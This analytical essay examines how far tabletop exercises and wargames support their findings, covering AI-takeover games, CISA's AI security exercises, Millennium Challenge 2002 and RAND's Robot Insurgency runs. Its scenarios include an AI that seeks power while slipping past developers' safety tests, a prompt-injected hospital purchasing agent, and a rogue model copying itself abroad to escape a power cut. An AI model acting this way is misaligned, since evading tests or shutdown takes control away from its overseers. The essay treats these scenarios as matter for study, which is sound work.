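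The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and international influence. If it gives up a race it would probably win, China has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. But a worried China has little to offer an American government and a leading developer that don't fear an AI takeover. Anyone can examine this argument without having seen either run.

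The two endings are weaker evidence for it, because the runs may have differed in other ways. The person playing the AIs draws their goals at random, and these can be benign, dangerous or mixed. In the second run, the AI sought power within some ethical limits. The developers' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly. China also had little time, because the scenario started about nine months before superintelligence. An earlier start might have helped it.

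Both endings provide little evidence about how likely a pause is. The first scenario assumed an American government able and willing to lead one, which is the hardest part of achieving a pause. But together the two runs suggest that which government wants the pause matters a great deal, and researchers can look for evidence on that outside the game. They could also study how persuasive AI is. In the exercise, an AI could take over the world by persuasion quite early, but the player was unsure whether real AIs would be that persuasive.

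### Findings that survive a teaching scenario

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the recurring patterns in their games next to many of the rules involved, which helps readers separate the designers' contribution from the players'. The table below separates the two for six patterns, using their descriptions of the rules and play.

| Reported pattern | Rules that favour it | What the players contributed |
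|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Research advances every round, while each new policy uses up an action | Governments could have acted early and mostly did not |
| Companies hide what they are doing | Any team may act in secret | American companies deceived their government much more often than Chinese ones did |
| China nationalises companies more easily | American attempts have to pass extra checks, which stand for resistance in Congress or the courts | Chinese government and company teams planned together without instructions to do so |
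| States that are behind attack the leader | Teams can hack and use force, and the game ends soon afterwards | They attacked when they could have negotiated or accepted defeat |
| Someone champions AI safety in almost every game | Safety research is on the technology tree, and unsafe AI makes everyone lose | A team took on the role, perhaps from personal conviction or to gain soft power |
| Humanity's survival depends on luck | Dice usually decide whether transformative AI is safe | Almost nothing |

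The last pattern is the clearest case of an assumption being reported as a finding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that a roll of the dice decided humanity's fate in virtually all of the races they describe, and that everyone should find this unacceptable. The facilitator typically rolled even when the players had agreed to slow down and kept their word. This rule may work very well for making players feel how uncertain AI safety is, but it isn't evidence of how large that uncertainty is.

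The rules on secrecy were the same for American and Chinese companies, so the difference between them must come from the players or from the facilitators' rulings. Most players were from Europe and North America, and the facilitators noticed that many were more comfortable in Western roles. The pattern is therefore reasonable evidence of how such people imagine Chinese companies, but much weaker evidence of how those companies behave.

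Findings are also more credible when players act against the designer's incentives. In a handful of games, players coordinated despite scarce talent, limited time and rewards for getting ahead. This suggests that people consider cooperating even under rules that favour a race, though it doesn't show how often real governments would cooperate. Researchers could study what the groups that coordinated did differently.

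Some findings need no evidence from the game once someone has thought of them. In the "Optimal China" run, missiles destroyed much of the world's computing capacity, which made Taiwan's chip production more important. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add 2 a month, they increase the total by 2 per cent a month. If an attack destroys 80 units, the same output adds 10 per cent a month to what remains. This is true regardless of who wrote the scenario or how the players behaved.

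The same test applies to policy recommendations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise governments to consider early whether they might need to nationalise AI companies, and suggest the United States might have to invoke the Defense Production Act or pass a new law. A lawyer can settle the legal question, but games in which the facilitators decided how hard it was to nationalise a company can't show whether nationalisation would make AI safer.

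Comparing the 43 games with those that were excluded may be the most useful way to test the claim that governments can't keep up. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on recent research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. They excluded games with this feature from the 43, which kept the rules consistent. But if governments did better with the policy tree, their slowness in the earlier games would partly reflect a shortage of policy ideas among the players.

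## Who takes part, what they will say, and the working relationships that result

If governments in Intelligence Rising were slow because the players had too few policy ideas, other players might have produced a different finding under the same rules. A sponsor would not always think to invite the people best suited to building capacity or to producing findings.

The pharmacist on weekend duty may have the most to learn from the hospital exercise, since she would be the first to notice the missing insulin. But a ministry that wants senior participants is unlikely to invite her.

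The most useful working relationship for her may be with the support engineer she would call at the developer. The minister's good relationship with the developer's chief executive won't help her much.

When a simulation is meant to produce findings, the right participants depend on the question. Security researchers are the best people to ask how a hidden instruction could leave a hospital ward without insulin, but they are a poor choice for showing how ministers would react, because they know too much about AI and have never had to defend a decision in parliament.

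Even if the organisers invite the right people, others may attend in their place. Suppose the official who would run the ministry's response is busy and sends a junior colleague. The colleague may learn a great deal, but the developer's head of security leaves with contact details for someone who would not run the response, and a researcher studying senior officials has data on a junior one. Relying on volunteers causes a similar problem. Officials who volunteer for an AI exercise are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues are, so they have less to learn and are less typical.

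### CISA's two exercises in 2024

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wanted two of its 2024 exercises to build working relationships and produce a written plan. It held the first at Microsoft's offices in June and the second in September, both through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies, other agencies and foreign governments.

The June exercise was the federal government's first with the private sector on AI security incidents. According to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, fifteen companies took part, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that part of the aim was to agree on a vocabulary and to connect companies new to the field with the JCDC's established partners.

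The September exercise took place at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, an AI company that had also attended in June. Scale AI reported more than 90 participants, including people from the financial sector. CISA had said in June that it would bring in organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and banking. Including such organisations was sensible, because a bank whose AI system is attacked needs a plan at least as much as the system's developer does.

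Both exercises simulated cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. CISA kept the details of the June incident secret at the time, but its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a web page about both events, now offers exercise scenarios to the public. Other organisers could also publish scenarios, which would let outsiders judge the design without revealing how any company coped.

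In January 2025 CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It guides the JCDC's partners on voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains what CISA may do with that information. CISA says about 150 AI specialists from the two exercises shaped the text, which is close to the exercises' combined attendance. If that figure counts each person only once, hardly anyone can have attended both exercises, and most participants had one meeting to get to know each other.

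### Writing a plan and testing it

On its web page about the exercises, CISA calls the September exercise a test of a draft playbook. In its announcement of the finished playbook, CISA says both exercises provided scenarios that helped refine the text. Both descriptions can be true, since an agency can test a draft, revise it and publish the result. But writing a plan together and testing it require different people and rules.

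When people write a plan together, every objection is useful and the text can change while they talk. The best participants know the subject or will have to live with the result. They leave feeling that the plan is partly theirs, which makes them more likely to use it.

In a test, the plan has to stay fixed during play, and the organiser has to decide beforehand what would count as failure, such as missing the two-hour deadline for warning all forty hospitals. The players should not have helped to write the plan, because authors know what an unclear sentence was meant to say and are reluctant to fail their own work. If the organiser changes the plan after the test, the new version needs its own test.

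CISA's published objectives for the two exercises read more like a joint drafting process than a test. They were to explore opportunities for sharing information, examine how companies respond, identify areas for improvement, and assess capabilities and needs. None of them sets a standard that the playbook could have failed to meet. The new participants in September made that exercise a better test, because some of them were presumably reading the draft for the first time. But Scale AI, which hosted the September exercise, had also taken part in June, and it later described the September exercise as a chance to "brainstorm best practices".

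Drafting was probably more useful for a first playbook in a new field. But CISA also says in its announcement that the scenarios helped "ensure" that the playbook addresses the challenges of AI security. Although two rounds of expert comment can improve a plan, they can't show that a bank's night shift could follow it.

### What people risk by admitting a weakness

Suppose the developer's head of security knows that her company would need six hours to switch off the purchasing agent remotely. If she tells the group, the ministry may write a one-hour limit into its next regulation, some hospitals may reconsider their contracts, and any competitor in the room will have a new sales argument. If patients later sue over missing insulin, their lawyers may ask for the notes from the exercise.

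Officials take risks too. If a ministry official admits that nobody has the legal power to suspend the agent, she may embarrass her minister, and another agency may use the admission to claim the job for itself. It is safer for both women to say that they would follow established procedures. An organiser who records that answer will overstate how well prepared the hospitals are.

Organisers usually respond by promising confidentiality. The promise can take several forms, and those that protect speakers more make the report less useful to readers.

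| Rule | What may leave the room | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Remarks with the speaker's name | Whether the speaker was in a position to know, and whether she stands by the remark |
| Chatham House Rule | Remarks, with nothing to show who made them or who else was there | Whether the claim fits other evidence |
| Approved text only | Whatever all participants agree to publish | The same, but only for claims that embarrass nobody |
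| Closed | The fact that the exercise took place | Nothing about what people said |

Removing names protects participants less than it seems to if the participant list is public. CISA named most of the June participants, so a report that quoted "a chip company" would have identified Nvidia.

CISA also published statements from ten companies the day after the June exercise. All ten praised the event or its aims, and none mentioned anything that had gone wrong, so an outsider can't learn from them which weaknesses came up. The companies may still have spoken openly during the exercise, since press statements are almost always positive.

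Confidentiality rules also do little to keep information from the other participants. In *Thoughts*, an undated set of reflections on a CISA exercise, Lucas praises the event but points out that a broad group can include a company's customers, competitors and suppliers. Companies may also see the Justice Department very differently from the Defense Department. Both sent people in June, as did the FBI. A company might willingly describe a flaw to a military customer but not in front of prosecutors.

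Lucas suspects that companies hold back less because they lack channels than because they believe sharing is riskier than staying silent. He suggests asking what specific information each organisation lacks, which would show what it might gain by taking part. He also suggests writing much more detailed rules about who may see what. He could imagine working with any of the organisations in the exercise at some point, but found it hard to define one rule for sharing information with all of them at once.

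Security teams already use a labelling scheme that partly achieves this. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, "red" information is only for the people who receive it, "amber" may go to those in their organisations and among their clients who need it, and "green" may circulate in the wider security community. The labels only restrict further sharing, and a competitor in the meeting still hears what is said, so the most sensitive admissions still need a smaller meeting.

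American companies also have some legal protection. The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The Act would probably cover a description of the malicious invoice, but probably not an admission that nobody answers the developer's emergency line at weekends, even though that admission might be the most useful information shared in the exercise.

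Even this protection is uncertain, because Congress has let the law lapse and then renewed it only temporarily. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035. Until Congress decides, a company's lawyers can't be sure that later reports will have the same protection as those sent today.

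Such caution tends to limit an exercise's lessons to ones that nobody objects to publishing. A participant from Cisco concluded from the June exercise that collaboration is key, that good information-sharing protocols are critical, and that trust between the public and private sectors is fundamental. These conclusions are reasonable, but most participants probably already believed them before the exercise.

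An organiser can sometimes use what a participant admits without reporting the admission. If the head of security mentions the six hours in confidence, the report can recommend that the ministry ask every supplier how long a remote shutdown takes. An engineer can then time one, and nobody needs to know what prompted the question. This works less well for findings about behaviour. "Officials delayed because they feared blame" means little unless readers know which officials, what they knew and what they feared.

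### Knowing whom to call

Romans, one of the organisers, told Axios that the June exercise had helped CISA work out whom to contact in the private sector when an AI incident happens, and had helped companies work out whom to contact in government. Reports of the exercise can make this sound like the participants' verdict. The participants who spoke publicly stressed other benefits. Cisco's participant wrote that the exercise had helped to build and reinforce trust, and Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks valued the chance to discuss current and future threats.

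Still, the claim is plausible, and it is more modest than most claims about exercises. Two people can exchange telephone numbers without admitting anything, so they get this benefit even if their conversation is guarded. Trust takes longer to build. The head of security will probably trust the ministry more if she tells an official about the six hours and nothing bad happens, but neither of them can know by the end of the afternoon whether anything bad will happen.

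A contact is also useful only while the person stays in the job, and many of CISA's people have left theirs. The JCDC's main support contract expired in July 2025, and one source told Cybersecurity Dive that the number of contractors from the firm that held it had fallen from more than 100 to 10. The JCDC had few federal employees of its own, and the contractors wrote its memos, arranged its meetings and helped maintain its relations with other agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations but declined to say what they were.

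CISA's losses extended well beyond the JCDC. CyberScoop reported that the agency had effectively closed a division that coordinated with businesses and with foreign, state and local governments. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that by May 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. An industry source said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

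Romans had described almost exactly this benefit two years earlier. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and the remark was about threat intelligence in general, so some of the contacts from 2024 may well have survived. Contacts between companies didn't depend on CISA's staffing. But a budget cut could still damage relationships that the exercises had helped to create.

CISA promised in January 2025 to update the playbook regularly, which is harder with fewer people to collect comments and arrange meetings. The playbook also assumes that CISA is the natural place to report an AI incident, which has become less clear. In October 2026 President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no sign of CISA in it. In May of that year,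 *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) had reported that some infrastructure operators had already formed their own alliance, whose biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis.

CISA may recover. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the acting director told staff in 2026 that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, and that the agency promises deeper partnerships in its new strategy. The new staff will need introductions. Calling every contact from the 2024 exercises to see who answers would be an easy way to find out how many introductions are needed.

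### An exercise for leaders of the animal movement

Sentient Futures, an organisation that wants AI to go well for animals as well as people, openly chose its players for their ability to influence the direction of the animal movement. In September 2025 it brought 19 of the movement's leaders together in Warsaw for a game about AGI and animal welfare, and gave them roles that matched what they already knew about. Some played advocates and funders, and others played governments, AI developers, farming companies, makers of alternative proteins or the media.

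The game was adapted from the AI Futures Project's exercise and lasted three hours. Its scenario began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI system for raising caged chickens domestically and in parts of Africa. Advocates campaigned against the system in several African regions but had little effect on consumers, who cared more about price and availability. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and the strike worked until AGI made them replaceable. By the last round, the United States and China were close to war, and governments cared far more about food security than animal welfare.

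The choice of players makes sense for field-building, because these are the people who could adopt a new strategy if the movement needs one. Some of them seemed to change their minds. One said the movement should stop focusing on what had worked in the past ten years, and another thought time was running out to influence the future for animals.

Sentient Futures published these reflections without names, mostly in paraphrase. One participant complained that the players representing animal organisations had been "woefully underprepared", which is franker than anything the ten companies said under their own names after CISA's June exercise. The animal advocates also risked less by speaking frankly, since no prosecutors were present. But the example shows that an organiser can publish unflattering remarks without identifying the people who made them.

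The same guest list weakens some of the findings. In the game, employees of AI companies who cared about animals became very rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. The organisers concluded that relationships with AI companies were essential for maintaining funding and legitimacy. But leaders of the animal movement played the roles of the AI companies, and they may overestimate how many engineers share their concerns. Sentient Futures acknowledges that the game was only as good as its players' ability to see the world as their characters would, and offers the results as a starting point for thinking about strategy.

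The evidence about the advocates is better, because people from the movement were playing people like themselves. These players had no strategy ready for rapid AI progress, and they fell back on campaigns that were too slow. Sentient Futures has published its materials so that other groups can run the game. Another organiser could give the AI companies' roles to people who work at AI companies and see whether the donations still happen.

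## Who decides what happens during play, and when the schedule overrides the result

No matter who plays the AI companies in a game, someone has to decide what happens as a result of their moves. The choice between fixed rules, dice and a facilitator's judgment affects what players learn from the outcome and what a researcher can conclude from it.

Suppose that in a two-hour exercise, attackers are running a stolen AI model in a data centre they have taken over. Ten minutes in, the team playing the government asks the grid operator to cut the power.

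A fixed rule might be that a power cut works if the team has found someone with legal authority to order it and has dealt with the backup generators. Players who fail can see what their plan lacked, and readers of the report can check the ruling. But the designer wrote the rule in advance, so a team that thinks of something cleverer gets no credit for it.

If dice decide the outcome, the cut might succeed on a five or a six. Rolling ends arguments quickly and teaches players to have a second plan ready. It also makes a good plan fail two times in three, and players may wrongly conclude that the plan was bad. A researcher can learn from what the team does next, but not from the failure itself.

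If players try to stop an AI model by cutting the power to its data centre, and nobody foresaw the idea, a facilitator who knows how data centres get their electricity can respond sensibly. The ruling is only as good as the facilitator's knowledge, and the facilitator usually also has to keep to the schedule. Suppose the second hour is about negotiating with foreign governments after the model has spread abroad. If the power cut works, there is nothing to negotiate about, so the facilitator rules that the model copied itself to another country three minutes before the power went out.

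The players get their lesson on diplomacy, and the after-action report records that the government failed to contain the model. But the report omits the plan this group made in ten minutes, which covered whom to call and under what authority. A grid operator could have checked that plan the next day. The players may also have learned that acting fast is pointless.

Downes-Martin and colleagues advise organisers to adjudicate by written rules that the sponsor has approved. They also advise keeping sponsors and other interested parties out of adjudication and having them play the adversary instead. Written rules help only if the people in charge follow them when the result is inconvenient, which the US military found hard to do in 2002.

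### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress ordered a large experiment on how the armed services would fight together in future, using live troops as well as computer simulation. The resulting event, Millennium Challenge, lasted three weeks, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 personnel. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, its purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly through better information and planning. Paratroopers and marines also trained in the field, on a timetable linked to the simulation. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002) notes that officials called the event a wargame, an exercise and an experiment, often in the same paragraph.

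The American side, Blue, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red had 90 people under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. The scenario was set in 2007, and Van Riper played a rogue commander in a Gulf state. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told reporters beforehand that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win.

Blue opened with an ultimatum that Red could not accept, so Van Riper decided to strike first. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier so that Blue could not intercept them. On 27 July, after more American ships had entered the Gulf, Red fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), an account based on interviews and the official report, puts the losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.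 Van Riper recalled that the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

The number of ships is disputed. The Guardian counted 16, according to a reader's comment under Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). The control group, which umpired the event, officially counted four, none of them a major warship. Control reached this number by working out how many ships Blue needed to carry on, according to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report the Pentagon declassified in 2024.

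Kernan needed the fleet because the live landings were still to come. Troops were waiting in North Carolina and California, and the Air Force had lent its transport aircraft for only 36 hours. He had the virtual ships refloated, and later told Zenko that he hadn't had much choice. The blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes General Peter Pace, the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, who defended the decision. Pace argued that a player who dies on the first day can either sit idle for the next thirteen or come back to life and provide thirteen more days of experiment.

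The event is remembered largely because control kept intervening after this. Red could still disrupt the landings, and from 29 July the exercise director gave instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The table lists some of control's decisions, with the reasons Van Riper recorded.

| What Red wanted to do | What control decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an aircraft bringing in Blue's forces | Refused | The computer running Blue's deployment schedule was short of memory, and nobody could stop or change the run |
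| Keep its air defences hidden | Had them switch on their radars so that Blue could destroy them | A live landing was due |
| Use chemical weapons if Blue invaded | Refused | It did not suit the commander's character; later, Blue's response would have been too secret for the exercise |
| Defend four islands | Scripted a surrender on two of them | Blue could not muster enough force to attack all four |
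| Hide its commander | Scripted his location each day until Blue killed him | Blue could not find him |

In one message from 29 July, control told Red's operators to "absorb expected BLUE strikes". According to Zenko, Van Riper gave up command after six days and stayed on as an adviser. Life During Wartime's *Ex-General Says Wargames Were Rigged* (2002) reports that the command's spokesman said at the time that there was no record that Van Riper had quit. It is also unclear how many times the fleet was refloated. Zenko describes one refloating, while War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* describes several, with Red losing capabilities each time.

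### What the organisers claimed, and how they defended the reset

The same spokesman announced that the event had validated all the major concepts, according to *X. Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006), from the same blog. Kernan was more careful at a Pentagon briefing a month after the event (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He was putting forward only two of the four main concepts. The other two, which were not ready, were "effects-based operations", which meant combining military force with diplomatic and economic pressure, and "operational net assessment", an intelligence tool for understanding the enemy as a whole.

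The scripting affected some claims much more than others. One concept Kernan put forward was a standing headquarters staff, which had helped a new corps get ready in days when the original one left for Afghanistan. The staff would have helped whether or not Red could shoot. But an Air Force general, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, said that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. If any of those strikes came after control had ordered the radars on, their success is weak evidence for stealth.

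At the briefing, Kernan denied deciding any outcome in advance, though he regretted using the words "free play". He argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. He also said the sinking was unrealistic, for two reasons. Real ships had to train in fixed lanes near the coast, and the software moved the whole simulated fleet there to match, although the Navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because these had started attacking civilian traffic.

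These objections are serious, and Van Riper's report only partly addresses them. A retired naval officer who had assessed the damage later removed every hit from air-launched missiles, because a software fault had kept Blue from shooting those missiles down. The correction reduced Blue's losses by one cruiser, but it doesn't show what would have happened to a fleet far out at sea with all its defences working. Red was also handicapped, because control had barred it from attacking the ships on their way to the Gulf.

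The explanations for the ban on chemical weapons are less convincing because they kept changing. At the briefing Kernan added a third explanation, that contaminated landing zones would have used up the 36 hours. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiments, repeated that such weapons did not suit the character Van Riper had been given. Van Riper maintained that the character would use them if Blue invaded.

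In its final report, which it kept from the public for at least eight years, Joint Forces Command conceded that control had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted" (quoted in Zenko). Van Riper concluded that the event could only count as a training exercise.

His supporters can also claim too much. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) treats the sinking as a finding about the real Navy, but it is a weak one if Kernan was right about the coast and the defences. A better finding came from Cash, who could see both sides' plans. He knew that Red was about to strike and watched Blue's staff fail to notice despite having the new intelligence tool, which is evidence against the tool however many ships sank.

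People also learned from the sinking. Bell called it a disaster "from which we all learned a great lesson", and he later set up at least twenty teams to challenge his own plans.

### When a restart is legitimate

Kernan could see that if he stopped, paratroopers would go home without a jump and the aircraft would not come back. At the briefing he said that with troops involved, organisers try to save whatever training they can, because training time is precious. The harm from a false finding was much harder to see, since it would come years later, to people who were not there. When organisers have only hours to choose between training and sound findings, they will usually choose training, even if nobody wants to deceive anyone.

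Umpires have also reversed results for worse reasons. When Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway, the umpires cancelled the sinking of several carriers to avoid offending their superiors, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002). A reader who sees only the final score can't distinguish such a reversal from a restart that kept training on schedule.

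Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, call a game healthy if it meets its objectives. By that definition, the same event can be healthy as training but unhealthy as a test, and the restart may be the reason for both.

In 2011 the US Army ran a simulation of the same kind of operation, a forced landing on hostile territory, with 496 participants and a proper procedure for overriding the computer. *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication* (Yanoschik, 2011) describes how it worked. Players filled in a slip stating what had happened, when and to whom. A team that included representatives of both sides, a technical expert and an analyst then investigated, and a recorder logged the decision. The team could correct the model's errors, but nobody could change a result to influence the findings.

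In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, a Blue player asked for fifteen soldiers back because an enemy had "appeared out of nowhere". The enemy soldier had spent about four hours creeping into the position unseen, so the defeat was real, though it felt like a software fault to the losing side. Admirals who say they would never fight that way may be right, but someone has to check their claim.

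Yanoschik allows the director to revive a unit that lost fairly if the others need an opponent to continue, as long as the log records it. The log also prevents false totals. If a side loses ten tanks, gets four back and loses those four again, the computer may report fourteen kills. In 2011, many slips were incomplete, and some players bypassed the procedure and went straight to the umpires to argue their case.

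A restart is therefore legitimate if the organiser announces it to everyone, keeps the first result and reports it with the reason for setting it aside. The report should also include any limits placed on the winning side afterwards. Play after the restart can then answer a different question, such as how a headquarters plans a landing once the sea is safe. The restart becomes a distortion when someone uses the later play to answer the question the first result already answered. Refloating the fleet could have met this standard, but telling the public that the concepts had been validated did not, because control had scripted Blue's victory.

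### Two hours, no troops and a planned second turn

Much less is at stake when the facilitator of the data-centre exercise overrules the power cut. No aircraft are waiting, and if the second hour goes unused, a dozen people lose an hour. But a deputy minister may have cleared the afternoon, someone has spent weeks writing the second turn, and the sponsor may be in the room. The facilitator is under less pressure to continue than Kernan was, but can give in more easily because a single sentence is enough to reverse the result.

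A reversal is also harder to detect in a discussion, because there is no result until the facilitator gives one. In 2002 anyone could compare control's result with those produced by a computer and a retired naval officer, and Van Riper had the rank and the temper to write 21 pages about the difference. If a facilitator says the model escaped three minutes before the power went off, there is no log to check that against. The players will probably take it for part of the story, and the note-taker will record that the model escaped.

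Short exercises can't entirely avoid artificial jumps in time. Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, observed that free-form games, which are loosely structured, can rarely follow a crisis from beginning to end. A facilitator who skips ahead three weeks has to assume what happened in between, which does no harm if the players and readers know it is an assumption.

The facilitator can declare a restart in about ten seconds by saying, "The power cut worked. For the next hour, assume that it didn't." The note-taker records the plan and how long it took, and the group still gets to practice diplomacy. What the players do next is evidence about how people like them negotiate once containment has failed, but it can't support a claim in the report that containment fails.

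The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France avoided the problem in another way. Their second turn concerned a competitor's model, so it could go ahead whatever the officials had done in the first, and nobody had to overrule a successful response. The drawback is that this design didn't require anyone to find out whether the officials' first response would have worked.

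## What a handful of runs can establish

RAND has described how it turns two hours of players' conversation into findings in its "Day After AGI" series. The sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France used the same method, which dates back to at least 1995. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise from that year about a conflict between Iran and the United States. The organisers ran it six times, changing it along the way so that each run could refine their ideas.

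The report by Smith and colleagues on their Robot Insurgency scenario is the most detailed account of the AI series. The four runs took place over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The players, who did not have to prepare, acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, an attack through self-driving vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

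### From a remark to a recommendation

Suppose a deputy minister in the hospital exercise says, "I suppose somebody would have to ring all forty of them." A note-taker listening for missing capabilities writes "fast way to warn hospitals". An analyst later combines this with a remark from another run about text messages, and the report lists a national alert system among the capabilities participants wanted. Each step is reasonable, but nobody in either run asked for one.

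RAND's note-takers listened for the key issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the playbooks they thought the government should write. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the notes also covered needs the discussion only implied. For example, players asked which machines the government could shut down without shutting down all of them. The analysts inferred that the government needs to know what machines are in use, to be able to work with the companies that run them, and possibly to have shutdown switches and manual backups.

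Analysts who had watched the sessions then went through the notes and picked out the judgments that had mattered most. They compared runs and drafted the report, and two RAND colleagues reviewed it. Smith and colleagues do not say whether two analysts sorted the notes separately and compared their results. That comparison would have shown how far the list of judgments depends on who compiled it, which a reviewer can't tell from the draft alone.

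The report lists seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. The findings take this form because the note-takers were looking for these things. Such notes would contain little about a player who thought an existing plan was good enough, or that the government should do less. The lists also leave out costs. In the second turn, every group wanted a way to attack the rogue AI, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players who had to pay for their choices from a fixed budget might have asked for much less.

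Organisers can at least make clear whose conclusions they are publishing. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, did this after a tabletop exercise on a pandemic. It presented the recommendations as the organisers' own, informed by the discussion, and told readers not to attribute them to the participants. This takes little effort and stops readers from mistaking an analyst's inference for the view of the officials who took part.

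### Observations, patterns and predictions

The claims in an after-action report can differ greatly in strength. They may be that something happened in the room, that it kept happening when other people played, or that it would happen in a real crisis.

| Claim | Example from the Robot Insurgency scenario | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Players in one run pointed out that the rogue AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks | The notes are accurate |
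| Pattern | All four groups tried to shut down infected machines | The runs were comparable, and the analysts applied the same rule to each in deciding what counted |
| Prediction | A real Principals Committee would try to shut down infected machines | The players, the scenario and the pressure were enough like the real ones |

Smith and colleagues mostly keep to observations and patterns. They distinguish what came up "in all exercises" from what came up in two or in one, call the report an initial view, and say that its list of capabilities is incomplete. In a footnote, they defer judgments about the best policies until RAND has analysed trends across enough runs of a single scenario. Few of the exercises in the earlier sections were reported with such clear limits.

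Girven makes a more ambitious claim about the series as a whole, writing that each new run shows how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To support that, RAND would need a measure of decision quality and runs in which the technology moved at different speeds. Its first 52 runs were spread across nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each, so they help less than they seem to. The total has since grown, but RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI describes the simulations as preparation for policymakers, industry leaders and others. Organisers with that purpose will naturally invite whoever most needs preparing, whether or not the new group is comparable with the last one.

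### Four out of four

The four Robot Insurgency runs had very different players. Current or former officials made up 2 of the 14 players in the first run, 3 of 13 in the second, 1 of 12 in the third and all 11 in the fourth. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and nine of the eleven analysts in the third run were junior. "Participants in all exercises" therefore refers both to a group of officials and to a group made up mostly of junior analysts playing cabinet members.

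Differences between participants can strengthen a pattern. If officials and junior analysts both try to shut down infected machines, the idea probably doesn't depend on government experience. But the evidence of what officials do comes mostly from a single run, the fourth.

RAND also changed the scenario and the options slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. This follows the practice of 1995 and makes sense if each run is supposed to improve on the last. But it makes counts across runs harder to interpret, because a topic that appears only in later runs may be a result of the changes.

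Some groups may have had less opportunity than others to raise a topic. In some runs, the facilitator asked players to "backcast", or work out what the government could have done before the crisis. Worries about security and civil rights came up in two runs, while players were backcasting about shutdown switches. If the other two groups never discussed shutdown switches, the worries came up in both of the runs where players discussed them, and "two out of four" makes the worries look less common than they were.

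Smith and colleagues' main finding is that identifying an attacker quickly is a key need. All four groups wanted to know who was behind the attack, but they could hardly have ignored the question, because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity and their first decision was how to respond to that uncertainty. The players' reasoning about how the answer would affect their response is more informative. They wanted to move forces quickly to deter China around Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. They saw that the United States could hardly do both at once.

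Four runs would be a small sample even if they had all been identical and unprompted. If groups of this kind try to shut down the machines 40 per cent of the time, the chance that four in a row do so is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6 per cent. The standard "exact" 95 per cent interval excludes only those underlying rates at which a result this extreme would have a probability below 2.5 per cent, so for four out of four it runs from about 40 to 100 per cent. The table gives the interval for other counts.

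| Result | 95% exact interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 4 runs | 7% to 93% |
| 4 of 4 runs | 40% to 100% |
| 6 of 6 runs | 54% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 runs | 69% to 100% |

It would take about 36 unanimous runs to raise the lower end of the confidence interval to 90 per cent. Public opinion came up in two of the four runs, which barely narrows down how often it would come up over many runs. These runs therefore don't show that officials care more about shutting down machines than about public opinion.

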